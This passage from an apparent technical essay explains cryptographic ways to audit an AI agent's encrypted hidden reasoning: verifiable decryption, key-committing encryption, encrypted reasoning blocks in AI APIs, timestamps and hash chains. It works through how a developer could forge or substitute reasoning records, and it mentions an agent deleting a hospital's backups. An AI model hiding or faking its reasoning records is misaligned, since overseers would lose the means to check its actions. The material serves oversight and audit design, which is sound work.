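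Suppose the developer falsely claims that the plaintext is 2. The mask would then have to be 4 ÷ 2 = 2, which is 12¹⁰ rather than 12³. With the same commitments and a challenge *c*, the first equation requires the response 7 + 3*c* and the second requires 7 + 10*c*. These agree only if *c* is 0. Different commitments can make the lie work for another challenge, but only for one of the eleven, and the developer must send the commitments before it learns the challenge. The lie therefore succeeds one time in eleven in the toy example. In a group of the size now common, with about 2²⁵⁶ members, the chance is about one in 10⁷⁷, and more computing power would not increase it.

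The exchange reveals nothing about the key, because anyone could write down the same record without having it. They could choose the challenge 2 and the response 2 first, then work backwards to the developer's commitments: 4² ÷ 18² = 8 and 12² ÷ 3² = 16. The auditor is still convinced, because the commitments arrived before the auditor chose the challenge. The argument that nothing leaks assumes that the auditor picks the challenge without regard to the commitments, but standard techniques extend it to auditors who do not.

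Reusing a random number can still expose the key. If the developer used 7 again with the same ciphertext and received the challenge 5, it would compute 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 0, and respond with 0. The auditor would see that raising the challenge by 3 had lowered the response by 2. Three times the key must therefore equal −2, which is equivalent to 9 in this arithmetic, so the key is 3. Software that produces these proofs needs a reliable source of fresh random numbers.

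*Dragoon* (Lu, Tang and Wang, 2020) sets out the properties that any such scheme should have. An honest proof always passes (completeness), nobody can feasibly pass with a false plaintext (soundness), and someone who knows only the public values could simulate the proof (zero knowledge). The paper applies verifiable decryption to a crowdsourcing market, where clients receive encrypted answers and must show that a worker did badly before refusing to pay. Producing that proof took two minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory with a general-purpose zero-knowledge system, but only 10 milliseconds and 50 megabytes after the problem was reduced to verifiable decryption.

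### What the auditor must know about the key

All of this assumes a properly made public key. The RSA example would fail if the developer had published the exponent 5 instead of 3. Both 1⁵ and 4⁵ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so the ciphertext 1 would have at least two plaintexts and the developer could choose between them.

Desmedt and colleagues describe a subtler trick, a variant of RSA with four primes instead of two. In an example with small numbers, Alice multiplies 3 × 11 = 33 and 5 × 17 = 85, and publishes their product, 2,805, with the exponent 3. She tells only her friends about the 33. A friend who wants to send her the message 4 computes 31, as before, and picks a random number below 85, such as 27. The friend then sends 2,407, the only number below 2,805 that leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33 and 27 when divided by 85. If the police demand the plaintext,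 Alice gives them 598. They cube it, divide by 2,805, get a remainder of 2,407, and correctly conclude that she has decrypted the message. 598 looks random to them, but her friends know to divide it by 33 and take the remainder, 4, as the message.

The police in this example receive a correct opening but still miss the message. An auditor expecting two pages of English would notice a page of noise, but an auditor expecting a column of session identifiers, which look random anyway, might not. The key holder can prevent this by proving that the public number has exactly two prime factors, and cryptographers have zero-knowledge protocols for that too.

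An ElGamal key is easier to check. The auditor confirms that 23 and 11 are prime and that 4 and 18 belong to the group of eleven. The auditor must also check that the claimed plaintext belongs to this group. Suppose the developer gives the plaintext as 14. The mask would be 4 ÷ 14 = 20, and with the challenge 2 the second equation would compare 12² with 16 × 20². Both leave a remainder of 6, so the false plaintext passes. It would pass with any even challenge, because 20 is the same as −3 in this arithmetic and an even power removes the minus sign. An auditor who checks the row of powers will reject 14 because it is not there.

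The auditor also needs to know that the public key was the developer's when it wrote the record. The pair (12, 4) decrypts to 9 under the public key 18, but to 3 under the public key 2, whose secret is 6, and a developer with both secrets can give a valid proof for either. A developer that plans ahead can do the same with full-size numbers. It chooses two readable texts *m₁* and *m₂* and two secret keys *x* and *x* + 1, and builds the ciphertext from *c₀* = *m₁* ÷ *m₂* and *c₁* = *m₁* × *c₀ˣ*. The first key decrypts this pair to *m₁*, and the second decrypts it to *m₂*. ElGamal is undeniable only once the public key is fixed, so a developer should register a single key for its logs, in a dated public place or in its contract with the hospital, before it writes any record that it may have to prove.

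A dishonest auditor could also trick the developer into revealing a record outside the agreed scope. Suppose the auditor has a copy of such a record's ciphertext, (12, 4). The auditor doubles the second number and submits (12, 8) as if it were a record within scope. The developer decrypts it to 18, and the auditor halves the answer to learn the original plaintext, 9. Desmedt and colleagues describe a version of this attack in which a law enforcement agency has an insider send the altered ciphertext while a warrant is in force. They recommend encryption that withstands such "chosen-ciphertext" attacks, for instance the Cramer–Shoup system, an adaptation of ElGamal.

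Camenisch and Shoup (2003), in *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms*, combined this protection with proofs. Their scheme binds a public label to each ciphertext, and decrypting under a different label reveals nothing about the message. A developer could use the session number and date as the label, so nobody could pass off one session's record as another's. The key holder can also prove that a ciphertext does or does not contain a particular value, without revealing anything else about the contents. This works for certain numerical properties, such as whether the encrypted number is the discrete logarithm of a given public value, which is far less than showing what two pages of prose mean. Camenisch and Shoup wanted such proofs to limit how much people must trust the key holder, though they note that a proof of correct decryption doesn't stop the key holder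 from leaking secrets.

An ElGamal ciphertext that uses 2,048-bit numbers holds about 250 characters, so two pages of text would not fit in one. Developers would normally encrypt only a session key this way, in which case the proof covers that key and not the record itself.

### Proofs that anyone can check

A transcript of the live Chaum–Pedersen exchange would not convince a judge, any more than a film of the game with the balls would. A method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986 removes the need for a live auditor. The developer computes the challenge itself by hashing its commitments together with the statement it wants to prove. The developer cannot predict the hash, so it still has to fix the commitments before it learns the challenge. This produces a short file that the auditor, the hospital and a court can each check for themselves.

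The proof's security depends on what goes into the hash. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, examined the internet voting system that Scytl built for Swiss Post. Several servers in turn shuffled and partly decrypted the encrypted votes, and gave Chaum–Pedersen proofs that they had decrypted correctly. The software hashed the public key, the mask and the two commitments, but left out the first half of the ciphertext (the 12 in the example above).

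A cheat could therefore choose that number last. With the secret key 3 again, suppose the cheat announces a false mask of 4 with the commitments 8 and 4. If the hash gives the challenge 2, the response is 2 as before and the first equation holds. The second equation requires a number whose square leaves the same remainder as 4 × 4² = 64, so the cheat picks 8. Both equations now hold, although the true mask for 8 is 8³, which leaves a remainder of 6.

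Lewis and colleagues produced two false proofs that passed verification. Using such proofs to attack an election would have been harder, because a corrupt server would have needed to know the random numbers that voters' devices had used. Even then, it could only have turned chosen votes into nonsense, not into votes for somebody else. The nonsense votes would have revealed a problem, but the formal audit would still have passed. Lewis and colleagues thought investigators might have had to make the servers release their secret keys to identify the culprit, which the proofs were supposed to make unnecessary. Swiss Post had not confirmed the finding when Lewis and colleagues published it. In a later paper with the same title, Haines, Lewis and colleagues reported that flawed cryptographic components undermined both the checks meant for individual voters and those meant for the public.

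The system's designers had written a security proof, and the decryption proof it described appears to have been correct, but the programmers implemented a different decryption proof from another specification. In the hospital case, the ciphertext has existed since March, so a developer could not choose part of it in June, as long as the auditor has an independent copy. An auditor should still check proofs with software from someone other than the developer and confirm that the hash covers the entire statement.

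### Proofs for one auditor only

A developer may not want a proof that anyone can check. If the auditor leaks the two pages along with such a proof, newspapers and competitors will know that the developer's ciphertext contains that text. Without a proof, the developer can say nothing and leave them unsure.

A live exchange seems to solve this, since its transcript convinces nobody else. In 1989 David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen used the same idea for "undeniable signatures", which nobody can verify without the signer's cooperation. These are unrelated to undeniable encryption. As Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003) explain, the protection can fail because the signer does not know who is being convinced. An auditor on a video call could pass on challenges chosen by a journalist, who would then be as sure of the answer as the auditor.

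Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo proposed a remedy in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (1996). The developer proves that either the decryption is correct or the developer knows the auditor's private key. The auditor has kept that key secret and so concludes that the decryption is correct. Nobody else can rule out that the auditor used the key to make a proof for a false decryption. The method works even if the proof is a file, and the auditor can no longer convince outsiders by relaying their challenges to the developer.

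If the hospital sues, however, a proof that convinces only the auditor is of little use to the court. The hospital would need a second proof from the developer, one that anyone can check, and the developer might refuse. Before the work begins, the auditor should settle which kind of proof the developer will give and whether a court or regulator can later obtain the other.

### Encryption that resists quantum computers

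A large quantum computer could break both RSA and encryption based on discrete logarithms. The leading replacements rely on lattice problems, in which small random errors hide the secret. Proofs of correct decryption are harder to construct for these replacements, because the key holder must also show that the errors are small.

A toy version shows why. It uses remainders after division by 101, chosen to lie between −50 and 50. The developer's secret is 2, and its public key is the pair (20, 42), where 42 is 20 × 2 plus twice a small error of 1. The logging machine encrypts the single bit 1 as (22, 45). The developer computes 45 − 2 × 22 = 1, which is odd, so the bit is 1. A dishonest developer could claim that its secret is 5 and its error is −29, since 20 × 5 − 58 is also 42. With that secret, 45 − 5 × 22 = −65, which becomes 36 after adding 101. This is even, so the bit would be 0. The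 claim can be recognized as false only because its error is too large.

Under the definition in *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2025), a decryption is correct only if the secret matches the public key, the decryption equation holds, and the secret and all the errors are small. The prover has to show that the secret and errors are small without revealing them, which makes lattice proofs large.

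Gjøsteen and colleagues found a comparatively simple method. The developer randomly splits its secret into two shares that add up to it, does half of the decryption with each share, and commits to the results. The auditor asks to see one share and repeats that half of the work. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, but a developer that cheated in either half has a one-in-two chance of being caught. After ten rounds, the chance of getting away with cheating is less than one in a thousand. The developer must also prove separately that the two shares add up to something small.

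For large batches, each round adds about 14 kilobytes and 4 milliseconds per ciphertext, so ten rounds take 140 kilobytes and 40 milliseconds. A file that anyone can check needs around a hundred rounds, because a cheat working alone can retry until the hash gives a favourable challenge. Gjøsteen and colleagues suggest giving a quick live proof first and a full one later. They add that even a few rounds may deter cheating if the penalty for being caught is heavy. A short proof would therefore suit an auditor on a site visit, since a developer caught in one false proof would lose its credibility on everything else.

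Other schemes need less space. Tjerand Silde's *Verifiable Decryption for BGV* takes 76 milliseconds per message in batches, and its proofs are 47 kilobytes per ciphertext, according to Gjøsteen and colleagues. *Verifiable Decryption from Learning with Rounding*, by Olaisen, Haines and colleagues (2024), cut the size by another factor of ten, to roughly 4 or 5 kilobytes. A Chaum–Pedersen proof can be as short as 64 bytes, but these larger proofs are still easily small enough for an audit. If OpenAI had encrypted a session key for each of the 1,300 transcripts that METR's researchers drew on, even Silde's proofs for all of them would have taken about 60 megabytes.

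The main demand for these schemes comes from electronic voting, where officials must decrypt ballots and convince the public of the result without releasing the key that would reveal how each person voted. More than 63% of the votes in Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election were cast online, according to Hough, Sandsbråten and Silde in *More Efficient Lattice-Based Electronic Voting from NTRU* (2024). In their quantum-resistant system, four servers shuffle and jointly decrypt the ballots, using a total of 875 kilobytes and 576 milliseconds per vote. That is less than half of what the best earlier lattice scheme required, but an election with a million voters would still generate 875 gigabytes of data.

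### If discrete logarithms became easy

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, but they did not name the algorithms. A developer therefore has reason to ask what would happen to its old records if ElGamal were one of them.

The ciphertext (12, 4) would still have only one plaintext under the public key 18, because that follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on any computation being hard. The live Chaum–Pedersen proof would also remain sound, since a cheat with unlimited computing power can still answer only one challenge in each group. But an auditor would hardly need the proof, because anyone could work out the secret key 3 from the public key 18 and read the record, along with every other record encrypted under the same key. Hough and colleagues raise this concern about ballots, which an attacker can copy now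 and decrypt years later, and they warn that the public may not be the first to learn that a system has been broken.

Proofs meant for a single auditor would be affected more if they relied on the same problem, because an outsider could compute the auditor's private key and forge them. Signatures based on discrete logarithms would also fail, and a developer that had used one to register its public key would need other evidence of which key it had in March.

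Pedersen commitments, which Camenisch and Shoup use, hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. But if discrete logarithms became easy to compute, whoever made a commitment could open it to any value. No scheme can guarantee both secrecy and a single possible opening against unlimited computing power, because if a ciphertext has only one plaintext, a sufficiently powerful computer can find it by trying every message and every random number. An old ElGamal record, by contrast, would remain good evidence if discrete logarithms became easy, but others could then read the patient and customer data it contains.

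## Symmetric encryption and the hidden reasoning of AI models

A public-key proof can show the auditor that the developer recovered the right session key. But the two pages are encrypted symmetrically, as stored logs normally are, because symmetric encryption is much faster and works on records of any length. The auditor therefore has no public key to re-encrypt the pages and compare the result with the stored ciphertext. With the most common symmetric formats, a dishonest developer can also build a ciphertext that opens under two different keys, so the decryption is not undeniable. The developer can prevent this by adding a few dozen bytes to each record, but has to do so before any dispute.

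### What a valid tag proves

Most modern systems use authenticated encryption, which hides a record and reveals whether anyone has altered it. The best-known version is AES-GCM, built on the standard cipher AES. The software uses the key to generate a keystream, a run of random-looking numbers, and adds it to the plaintext to produce the ciphertext. It then computes a short authentication tag from the ciphertext and the key. Whoever decrypts the record computes the tag again and rejects the record if the tags differ.

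A toy version uses remainders on division by 11. Key A produces the keystream 4, 7, 2 and two more secret numbers, *h* = 2 and *s* = 5. The message (1, 2, 5) becomes the ciphertext (5, 9, 7). For a ciphertext (*C₁*, *C₂*, *C₃*), the tag is

*C₁h³* + *C₂h²* + *C₃h* + *s*,

which here is 40 + 36 + 14 + 5 = 95, or 7. If someone changes the first number of the ciphertext to 6, the correct tag becomes 4 and the old one fails. An outsider who doesn't know *h* and *s* can only guess the new tag. In real AES-GCM, a guess succeeds about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts for a short record.

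The developer does know *h* and *s*. In June it can encrypt any text under the March key and compute a tag as valid as any from March. A valid tag therefore shows only that someone with the key made the ciphertext, not when they made it.

An auditor who has the key can check the tag but could also have produced it, so a judge would have to decide whether to believe the auditor or the developer. A digital signature avoids this problem because checking it requires no secret.

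### One ciphertext, two keys

Suppose the developer also has a key B, with the keystream 9, 3, 8 and the secrets *h* = 3 and *s* = 1. Under key B, the ciphertext (5, 9, 7) decrypts to (7, 6, 10). The tag calculation gives 135 + 81 + 21 + 1 = 238, which again leaves a remainder of 7. The same ciphertext and tag are valid under both keys, so the developer can choose which key to reveal.

The developer arranged this in advance. It set the first number to 5 so that key A would give 1, and the second to 9 so that key B would give 6. It left the third number, *x*, open. The tag is then 4 + 2*x* under key A and 8 + 3*x* under key B, and these agree when *x* is 7. The same method works in AES-GCM, where one spare 16-byte block is enough to make the tags agree.

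The developer can choose what each part of the ciphertext decrypts to under only one of the two keys. Under the other key, that part decrypts to noise. In two pages of plain text, an auditor would see the noise as long stretches of random characters, but many picture and document formats have places where it goes unnoticed. The developer could therefore hide the noise in a log that also stores attachments or encoded data.

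The developer must also prepare the trick when it encrypts the record. If it encrypted the record honestly in March, it cannot feasibly find a second key in June that passes the tag check, and such a key would almost certainly produce only noise. In the hospital case, the developer could have learned of the deletion within minutes and prepared the trick when it encrypted the log that evening. The auditor cannot tell from the ciphertext whether this happened.

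### Fixing the key in advance

Key-committing encryption prevents the trick, because no ciphertext opens validly under two keys. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to add this property to AES-GCM. The software puts a fixed string of zeros in front of every message before encrypting it, and rejects any decryption that does not begin with that string. In the toy version, key A encrypts a leading 0 as 4. Key B decrypts that 4 to 6 instead of 0, so the software rejects key B.

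The string of zeros has to be long enough to keep a developer from finding two keys that agree. With 16 bytes, a developer could expect to find such a pair after about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is feasible for a large company. Using 32 bytes raises that to about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is beyond anyone's reach, and adds only those 32 bytes and a negligible amount of computing. Amazon's encryption library for developers has offered a similar protection since 2020 by storing a value derived from the key next to each ciphertext, which adds about thirty bytes.

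A developer that wants to keep plain AES-GCM can instead publish a commitment to its key before using it. One short hash then covers every record encrypted under that key. But opening the commitment directly reveals the key, so this works best when each key covers few records or when the developer can give a zero-knowledge proof.

Message franking commits to the message rather than the key. Facebook introduced it in 2016 so that people could report abusive messages that Facebook itself could not read. It works as follows:

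1. The sender's app picks a random number *r* and computes a commitment *c* to the message. It encrypts the message and *r* together, and sends *c* alongside.
2. Facebook cannot read the message. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag over *c* and details such as the sender and time, and passes everything on.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and *r*, and checks that they match *c*. If they do not, it discards the message.
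4. To report abuse, the recipient sends Facebook the message, *r*, *c* and the tag. Facebook checks that the message matches *c* and that the tag is its own.

Facebook's design prevents the sender from later denying the message to Facebook and the recipient from inventing one. It adds three values to each message (*r*, *c* and the tag), each 32 bytes long. But only Facebook can check its tag, so a report that convinces its moderators proves nothing to a court. To convince outsiders, an AI developer would need to replace the tag with a digital signature.

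In *Fast Message Franking* (2018), Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues found a gap in Facebook's original design, which encrypted attachments with ordinary AES-GCM. They built a ciphertext that opened to one picture under one key and a different picture under another. A sender could use it to show someone an abusive picture, while the recipient's report to Facebook contained only a harmless one. An auditor who receives a record and a key from a developer that prepared both faces the same risk.

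### Opening one record and keeping the rest closed

Once a record can have only one content, the developer still has to open it without opening everyone else's. The cheapest method is to give each record its own key. The developer keeps one master key *K* and computes the key for session *i* as

*Kᵢ* = *H*(*K*, *i*),

where *H* is a hash function. It stores none of these keys, because it can compute them again when needed. When the auditor asks about 3 March, the developer reveals the key for that session. The auditor decrypts the record independently and cannot work back to the master key or to any other session's key. If the encryption is key-committing, this proves correct opening and needs no zero-knowledge proof.

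The developer can also use a separate key for each step of a session. It could then withhold the keys to steps that contain patients' names, and the auditor would see where the gaps are. It could also derive a key for each day and derive that day's session keys from it, so that revealing the daily key would let the auditor decrypt all of that day's sessions.

A developer can instead commit to the plaintext. When the model finishes, the logging machine computes a commitment to the record, signs it together with the session number and time, and sends the result to the hospital. In June the developer opens the commitment. The check doesn't involve the encryption, so the developer can use any encryption format or change its keys in the meantime, as long as it keeps the commitment's random number with the record. The commitment and a conventional signature take about a hundred bytes.

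The signature lets the hospital show a judge that the developer made this commitment. It does not prove the date, because the developer could have signed a commitment with a false date. The hospital already had the commitment in March, and that rules out a forgery in June.

The third method is a zero-knowledge proof of symmetric decryption. The developer proves that it knows the key behind its published commitment and that this key decrypts the ciphertext to the two pages, without revealing the master key or a session key. This suits a company with years of logs encrypted under a single key, as long as it committed to that key in time. The developer can also prove the decryption of part of a record and keep the rest hidden.

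These proofs take more computation than the public-key proofs. AES has no simple algebra to exploit, so the developer has to prove each step of the cipher. AES with a 128-bit key takes about 5,000 logical AND operations on single bits to encrypt 16 bytes of text. Two pages of text, totaling 6,000 characters, therefore take about 1.9 million.

*QuickSilver* (Yang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021), a system for live proofs, handles several million such operations a second on an ordinary computer and sends about one bit for each. At that rate, apart from the set-up, two pages would take about a second and 240 kilobytes, and an agent's transcript of a million characters a minute or two and about 40 megabytes.

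A proof that anyone can check is larger or takes longer to make. In FAEST, a signature scheme that Baum, Braun and colleagues introduced in 2023, each signature contains a proof that the signer knows a particular AES key. A signature takes a few milliseconds to produce and occupies about 5 kilobytes, but it covers only a block or two of AES. With the same technique, a proof for two pages would probably take several hundred kilobytes. Other systems produce smaller proofs but need more computing. In *DECO* (2020), Zhang, Maram and colleagues proved facts about encrypted web traffic with proofs that were smaller than 2 kilobytes and took 3 to 13 seconds to make. These figures are three to six years old, so current software should do better.

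These times are acceptable for an audit of a few sessions. But a developer that designs its logs from scratch has little reason to accept them, because separate keys achieve nearly the same result in almost no time.

### What AI companies give their customers

The leading AI companies already give customers encrypted records of hidden reasoning. A customer that builds its own agent usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task, but the company doesn't want the customer to read that reasoning and may not want to store it. The server therefore returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. If the hospital's agent works this way, the hospital may still have its blocks from 3 March.

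In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green published *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, which describes how these blocks look from outside. The core of each was a random-looking string that behaved as an authenticated ciphertext. The string grew when the model reasoned longer, and the server returned an error if Green changed any part of it. Green guessed that OpenAI's blocks followed Fernet, a public standard that combines AES with a separately keyed tag. Anthropic's blocks had a more complicated layout that suggested AES-GCM or a similar cipher, ChaCha20.

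The field that holds this data in Anthropic's API is named "signature". Green tested a 64-byte part of it and concluded that there appeared to be no actual signature. A real signature would let the hospital prove to a court that Anthropic had produced the block, while an authentication tag can convince only Anthropic.

Both companies' servers also accepted unaltered blocks in other sessions and other customers' accounts. Green inferred that each company probably used a single global key for all the reasoning it sent out. He pointed out that the reasoning was effectively in escrow under that key, even for customers who choose a service that stores none of their data. A global key also makes key disclosure as drastic as it was for Lavabit, because the key that opens the hospital's block would open everyone else's.

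If Green's guesses about the formats are right, neither company's blocks are key-committing unless that company has added something outsiders cannot see. AES-GCM and ChaCha20 with its usual tag both allow the two-key trick. Fernet allows a version of it, because someone can keep the key for the tag and change the key for the text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider had described its cryptography in detail as of July 2026.

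### What the documentation now says

The companies have since restricted where a block will work. Anthropic's *Thinking* (November 2026 version) describes the signature field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The API uses this field to verify that Claude, Anthropic's model, generated the block. Customers should treat the field as opaque, and no display setting gives them the raw reasoning. An earlier Anthropic page, *Building with extended thinking*, invited customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team.

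Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. The check applies to all accounts on the two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. On four models, including the two newest, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic made these changes mainly to stop competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning.

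OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default when it is not storing the conversation, and does not release the raw text. Its API removes any block of encrypted reasoning that comes from another organisation or an incompatible model. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes a block if the customer has edited the earlier conversation or changed the identifier for the end user.

Google calls its blocks "thought signatures", which its *Thought signatures* defines as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. They do not expire, according to Google's *사고 서명*, the Korean documentation for its cloud service. The service rejects a damaged block and ignores an intact one that belongs to a different conversation, model or project.

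These rules make part of Green's finding out of date, since the newest Claude models no longer accept blocks from unrelated accounts. The companies may still use global keys, because a server could encrypt every block under one key and enforce the rules by including the account and a fingerprint of the conversation in the data that the tag protects.

### What a customer can prove with a block

If the hospital kept copies of its blocks, the developer can no longer replace the ciphertext. If the hospital also gave a fingerprint of the block to a notary on 3 March, it can prove that the block existed that day. The developer would then have to make two pages written in June match a block from March, which it could not do if it had encrypted honestly.

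But the hospital can't read the block, show anyone what it contains, or prove that the provider made it. Without the key, the encrypted part looks like random data, and the provider could say that the hospital invented it. The hospital could send the block back to the API to see whether the server accepts it, but a judge would then be relying on the provider's own server. A successful request also would not prove that the server had accepted the block, because Anthropic's API drops a block from an unlinked account and still answers without an error.

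Google lets a customer who moves a conversation from another model skip the signature check by putting either of two published placeholder texts in the signature field. A saved conversation can therefore contain a "signature" that never held any reasoning.

The hospital may have two weaker kinds of evidence. The first is a readable summary of the reasoning, if it asked for one. A summary that mentioned backups would cast doubt on two pages that call them temporary files, but a matching summary would not confirm the pages' exact wording. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, and Anthropic's newest models omit them by default.

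The other is length. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens in each response, so the hospital could notice if the text it later received was far too short. Panfilov and colleagues reported in August 2026 that they had recovered hidden reasoning. They could not guarantee that the recovered text was exact, and they used reported token counts as a rough check. A dishonest developer would know the count and could forge a text of the right length, so a match proves little.

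An audit may depend on the customer keeping the encrypted blocks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. The customer then has the only copy of the ciphertext and OpenAI has the only key, so an auditor needs both to cooperate. Removing personal data can also destroy evidence. Anthropic tells customers who remove personal data from a conversation to remove every later block of reasoning too. A hospital that did this without archiving the original would have no copy of those blocks to decrypt.

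### What a provider would have to add

A provider could let an auditor open these blocks with proof and still keep the reasoning hidden from customers. It could adapt message franking, with its own server as the sender. For each block of reasoning *m*, the server would:

1. pick a random number *r*, compute the commitment *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), and encrypt *m* and *r* together;
2. use a separate key for each block, derived from a master key, and a key-committing format;
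3. sign *c* together with the time, the model's name, and fingerprints of the ciphertext and the preceding conversation;
4. return *c* and the signature to the customer next to the block.

If a dispute arose, the hospital would give the auditor the block, the commitment, the signature and the conversation. The provider would decrypt the block and reveal *m*, *r* and the key for that block, but not its master key. The auditor would check the signature, recompute the commitment, and decrypt the block to confirm that it contains *m*.

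Because *r* is sent inside the block, the provider would not have to store anything for each customer, and the scheme would work even where the provider has promised to keep no data. The provider would have to keep old master keys for as long as anyone might need the evidence, and publish the public key for its signatures. It would also have to remove *r* before passing the reasoning back to the model. Otherwise, someone who got the model to repeat its reasoning might also obtain *r*, and could then confirm that the text was exact.

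Signing would add less than 200 bytes per block with today's common signatures. The smallest version of ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, which is still small compared with several pages of reasoning. The commercial drawback could be larger, because the provider can no longer deny having produced a block it has signed, and a customer could use a damaging block against it in court.

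Green recommended, for security, that providers stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts. Separate keys would help with both this and audits. A provider already redesigning its blocks could therefore add the commitment and signature with little extra work.

In message franking, the recipient's app checks the commitment as soon as a message arrives, but the hospital cannot do this because it cannot read the reasoning. A dishonest provider could put harmless text in both the block and the commitment on 3 March, and every later check would pass.

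There is some practical protection against this. According to Anthropic, the server decrypts the returned block to reconstruct the original reasoning so that the model can continue from it. If the block held a harmless substitute, the agent would resume from the wrong notes and might work badly. This gives some reason to believe that the two pages are the text the model was working from, whether or not that text reflected the computation behind the deletion. But the provider could keep the real reasoning elsewhere and ignore the block's contents, and no proof about the ciphertext would reveal that.

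## Showing that a record is original and that none are missing

In the hospital case, even a perfect proof of decryption would not show that an employee wrote pages in June or that there is a second record nobody mentioned. To rule out both frauds, the developer needs evidence held by parties it does not control, such as a timestamping service, a witness with a copy of a record's fingerprint, or the hospital itself.

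### Dating a record

The developer's logging machine can sign each record as the model produces it, but the developer sets the machine's clock and could sign a false date. To prevent this, the developer can send a hash of the record to an outside timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. The service never receives the record itself. Its signature shows that the record existed no later than the stated time.

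To rule out a forgery made on the afternoon of 3 March itself, the developer has to commit to the record before anyone knows how the session will turn out. For example, the developer could send every command with a commitment to the model's latest reasoning, and the hospital's storage system could refuse any command without one. The developer would then have fixed the reasoning before the backups were gone. It could still automatically replace the reasoning for every command with harmless text before committing, but it could not wait to see which commands went wrong.

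The timestamping service might be dishonest, or might have closed by the time of a trial. A draft internet standard, *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), instead places the hash in Bitcoin's ledger, which neither the log's operator nor any single authority controls. Anyone can check the proof without contacting the service that made it. Bitcoin's timestamps can be off by an hour or two, so the proof can rule out a forgery made months later but not one made the same afternoon.

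### Anthropic's hashes of undisclosed flaws

Anthropic uses published hashes to show that it has information it cannot yet release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported in April 2026 that a new model had found thousands of serious software flaws, more than 99% of them still unpatched. Because publishing the details would have helped attackers, the company published hashes of the reports and attack programs that the article mentioned, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues note that a hash proves nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty".

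Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes in its public ledger by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document with the affected project, the location of the flaw, the severity ratings, the steps to reproduce it and other details. Once Anthropic reveals the document, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger. The listed contents do not include a random number, so the hash hides a flaw only because nobody could guess the whole document. A short log entry such as "backup deleted" would need a random number because someone could guess the entry and check the guess against the hash.

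Anthropic does not remove a finding's hash or date from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. If it edits the details, the new version gets its own entry. Without these rules, a company could commit to several versions of a story and later show only the convenient one.

The dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a hash existed by a certain day, an outsider needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day.

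The ledger also cannot show that it is complete. About three weeks after the ledger launched, Patrick Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw in Anthropic's original announcement with a public identification number. Anthropic's dashboard now lists the flaw. Garrity could notice the omission because the flaw was already public, but nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed if the ledger had left out a flaw that the company had never mentioned.

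### Hash chains

A log has to fix the order and number of its records as well as their contents. The simplest way is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest record *eᵢ* and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*).

If the developer changes record 40 out of 100, *h₄₀* changes, and so does every later hash up to *h₁₀₀*. An auditor with an old copy of *h₁₀₀* will see that the two no longer match, but an auditor without one can't detect the change, because the developer can quickly recompute the rest of the chain.

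A chain also passes verification if its newest records are missing, because the remaining links are intact. Shaw (2026) demonstrated this in *No Decision Without a Record*, using a system that allows or refuses AI agents' actions. When Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes erased seven decisions that the system had already sent out, but every chain still passed verification.

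In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a way to protect old log entries from an intruder. The logging machine protects each entry with a new key, which it derives from the previous key. It then destroys the previous key, so someone who takes over the machine on Thursday cannot forge Wednesday's entries. This scheme could have eased METR's doubts about whether agents had altered the message board. But the developer could still forge entries, because it can keep the first key and regenerate all the others. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) adds that such schemes need careful key management and that an auditor has to check the entries in sequence.

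### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without going through the rest. In a log of eight records, *h*(3) is the hash of record 3, and *h*(3–4) is the hash of *h*(3) and *h*(4) together. Hashing in pairs turns eight hashes into four, then two, and finally one, *h*(1–8), called the root. The developer signs and publishes the root and the number of records.

Suppose the hospital's record is number 3. To prove that it is in the log, the developer sends the auditor the record and three hashes: *h*(4), *h*(1–2) and *h*(5–8). The auditor then works up the tree:

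1. Hash record 3 to get *h*(3), and combine it with *h*(4) to get *h*(3–4).
2. Combine *h*(1–2) with that to get *h*(1–4).
3. Combine that with *h*(5–8) to get *h*(1–8), and compare it with the published root.

A different record would produce a different root. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven records, as long as each hash includes a random number to prevent guessing. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design whose proofs took 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

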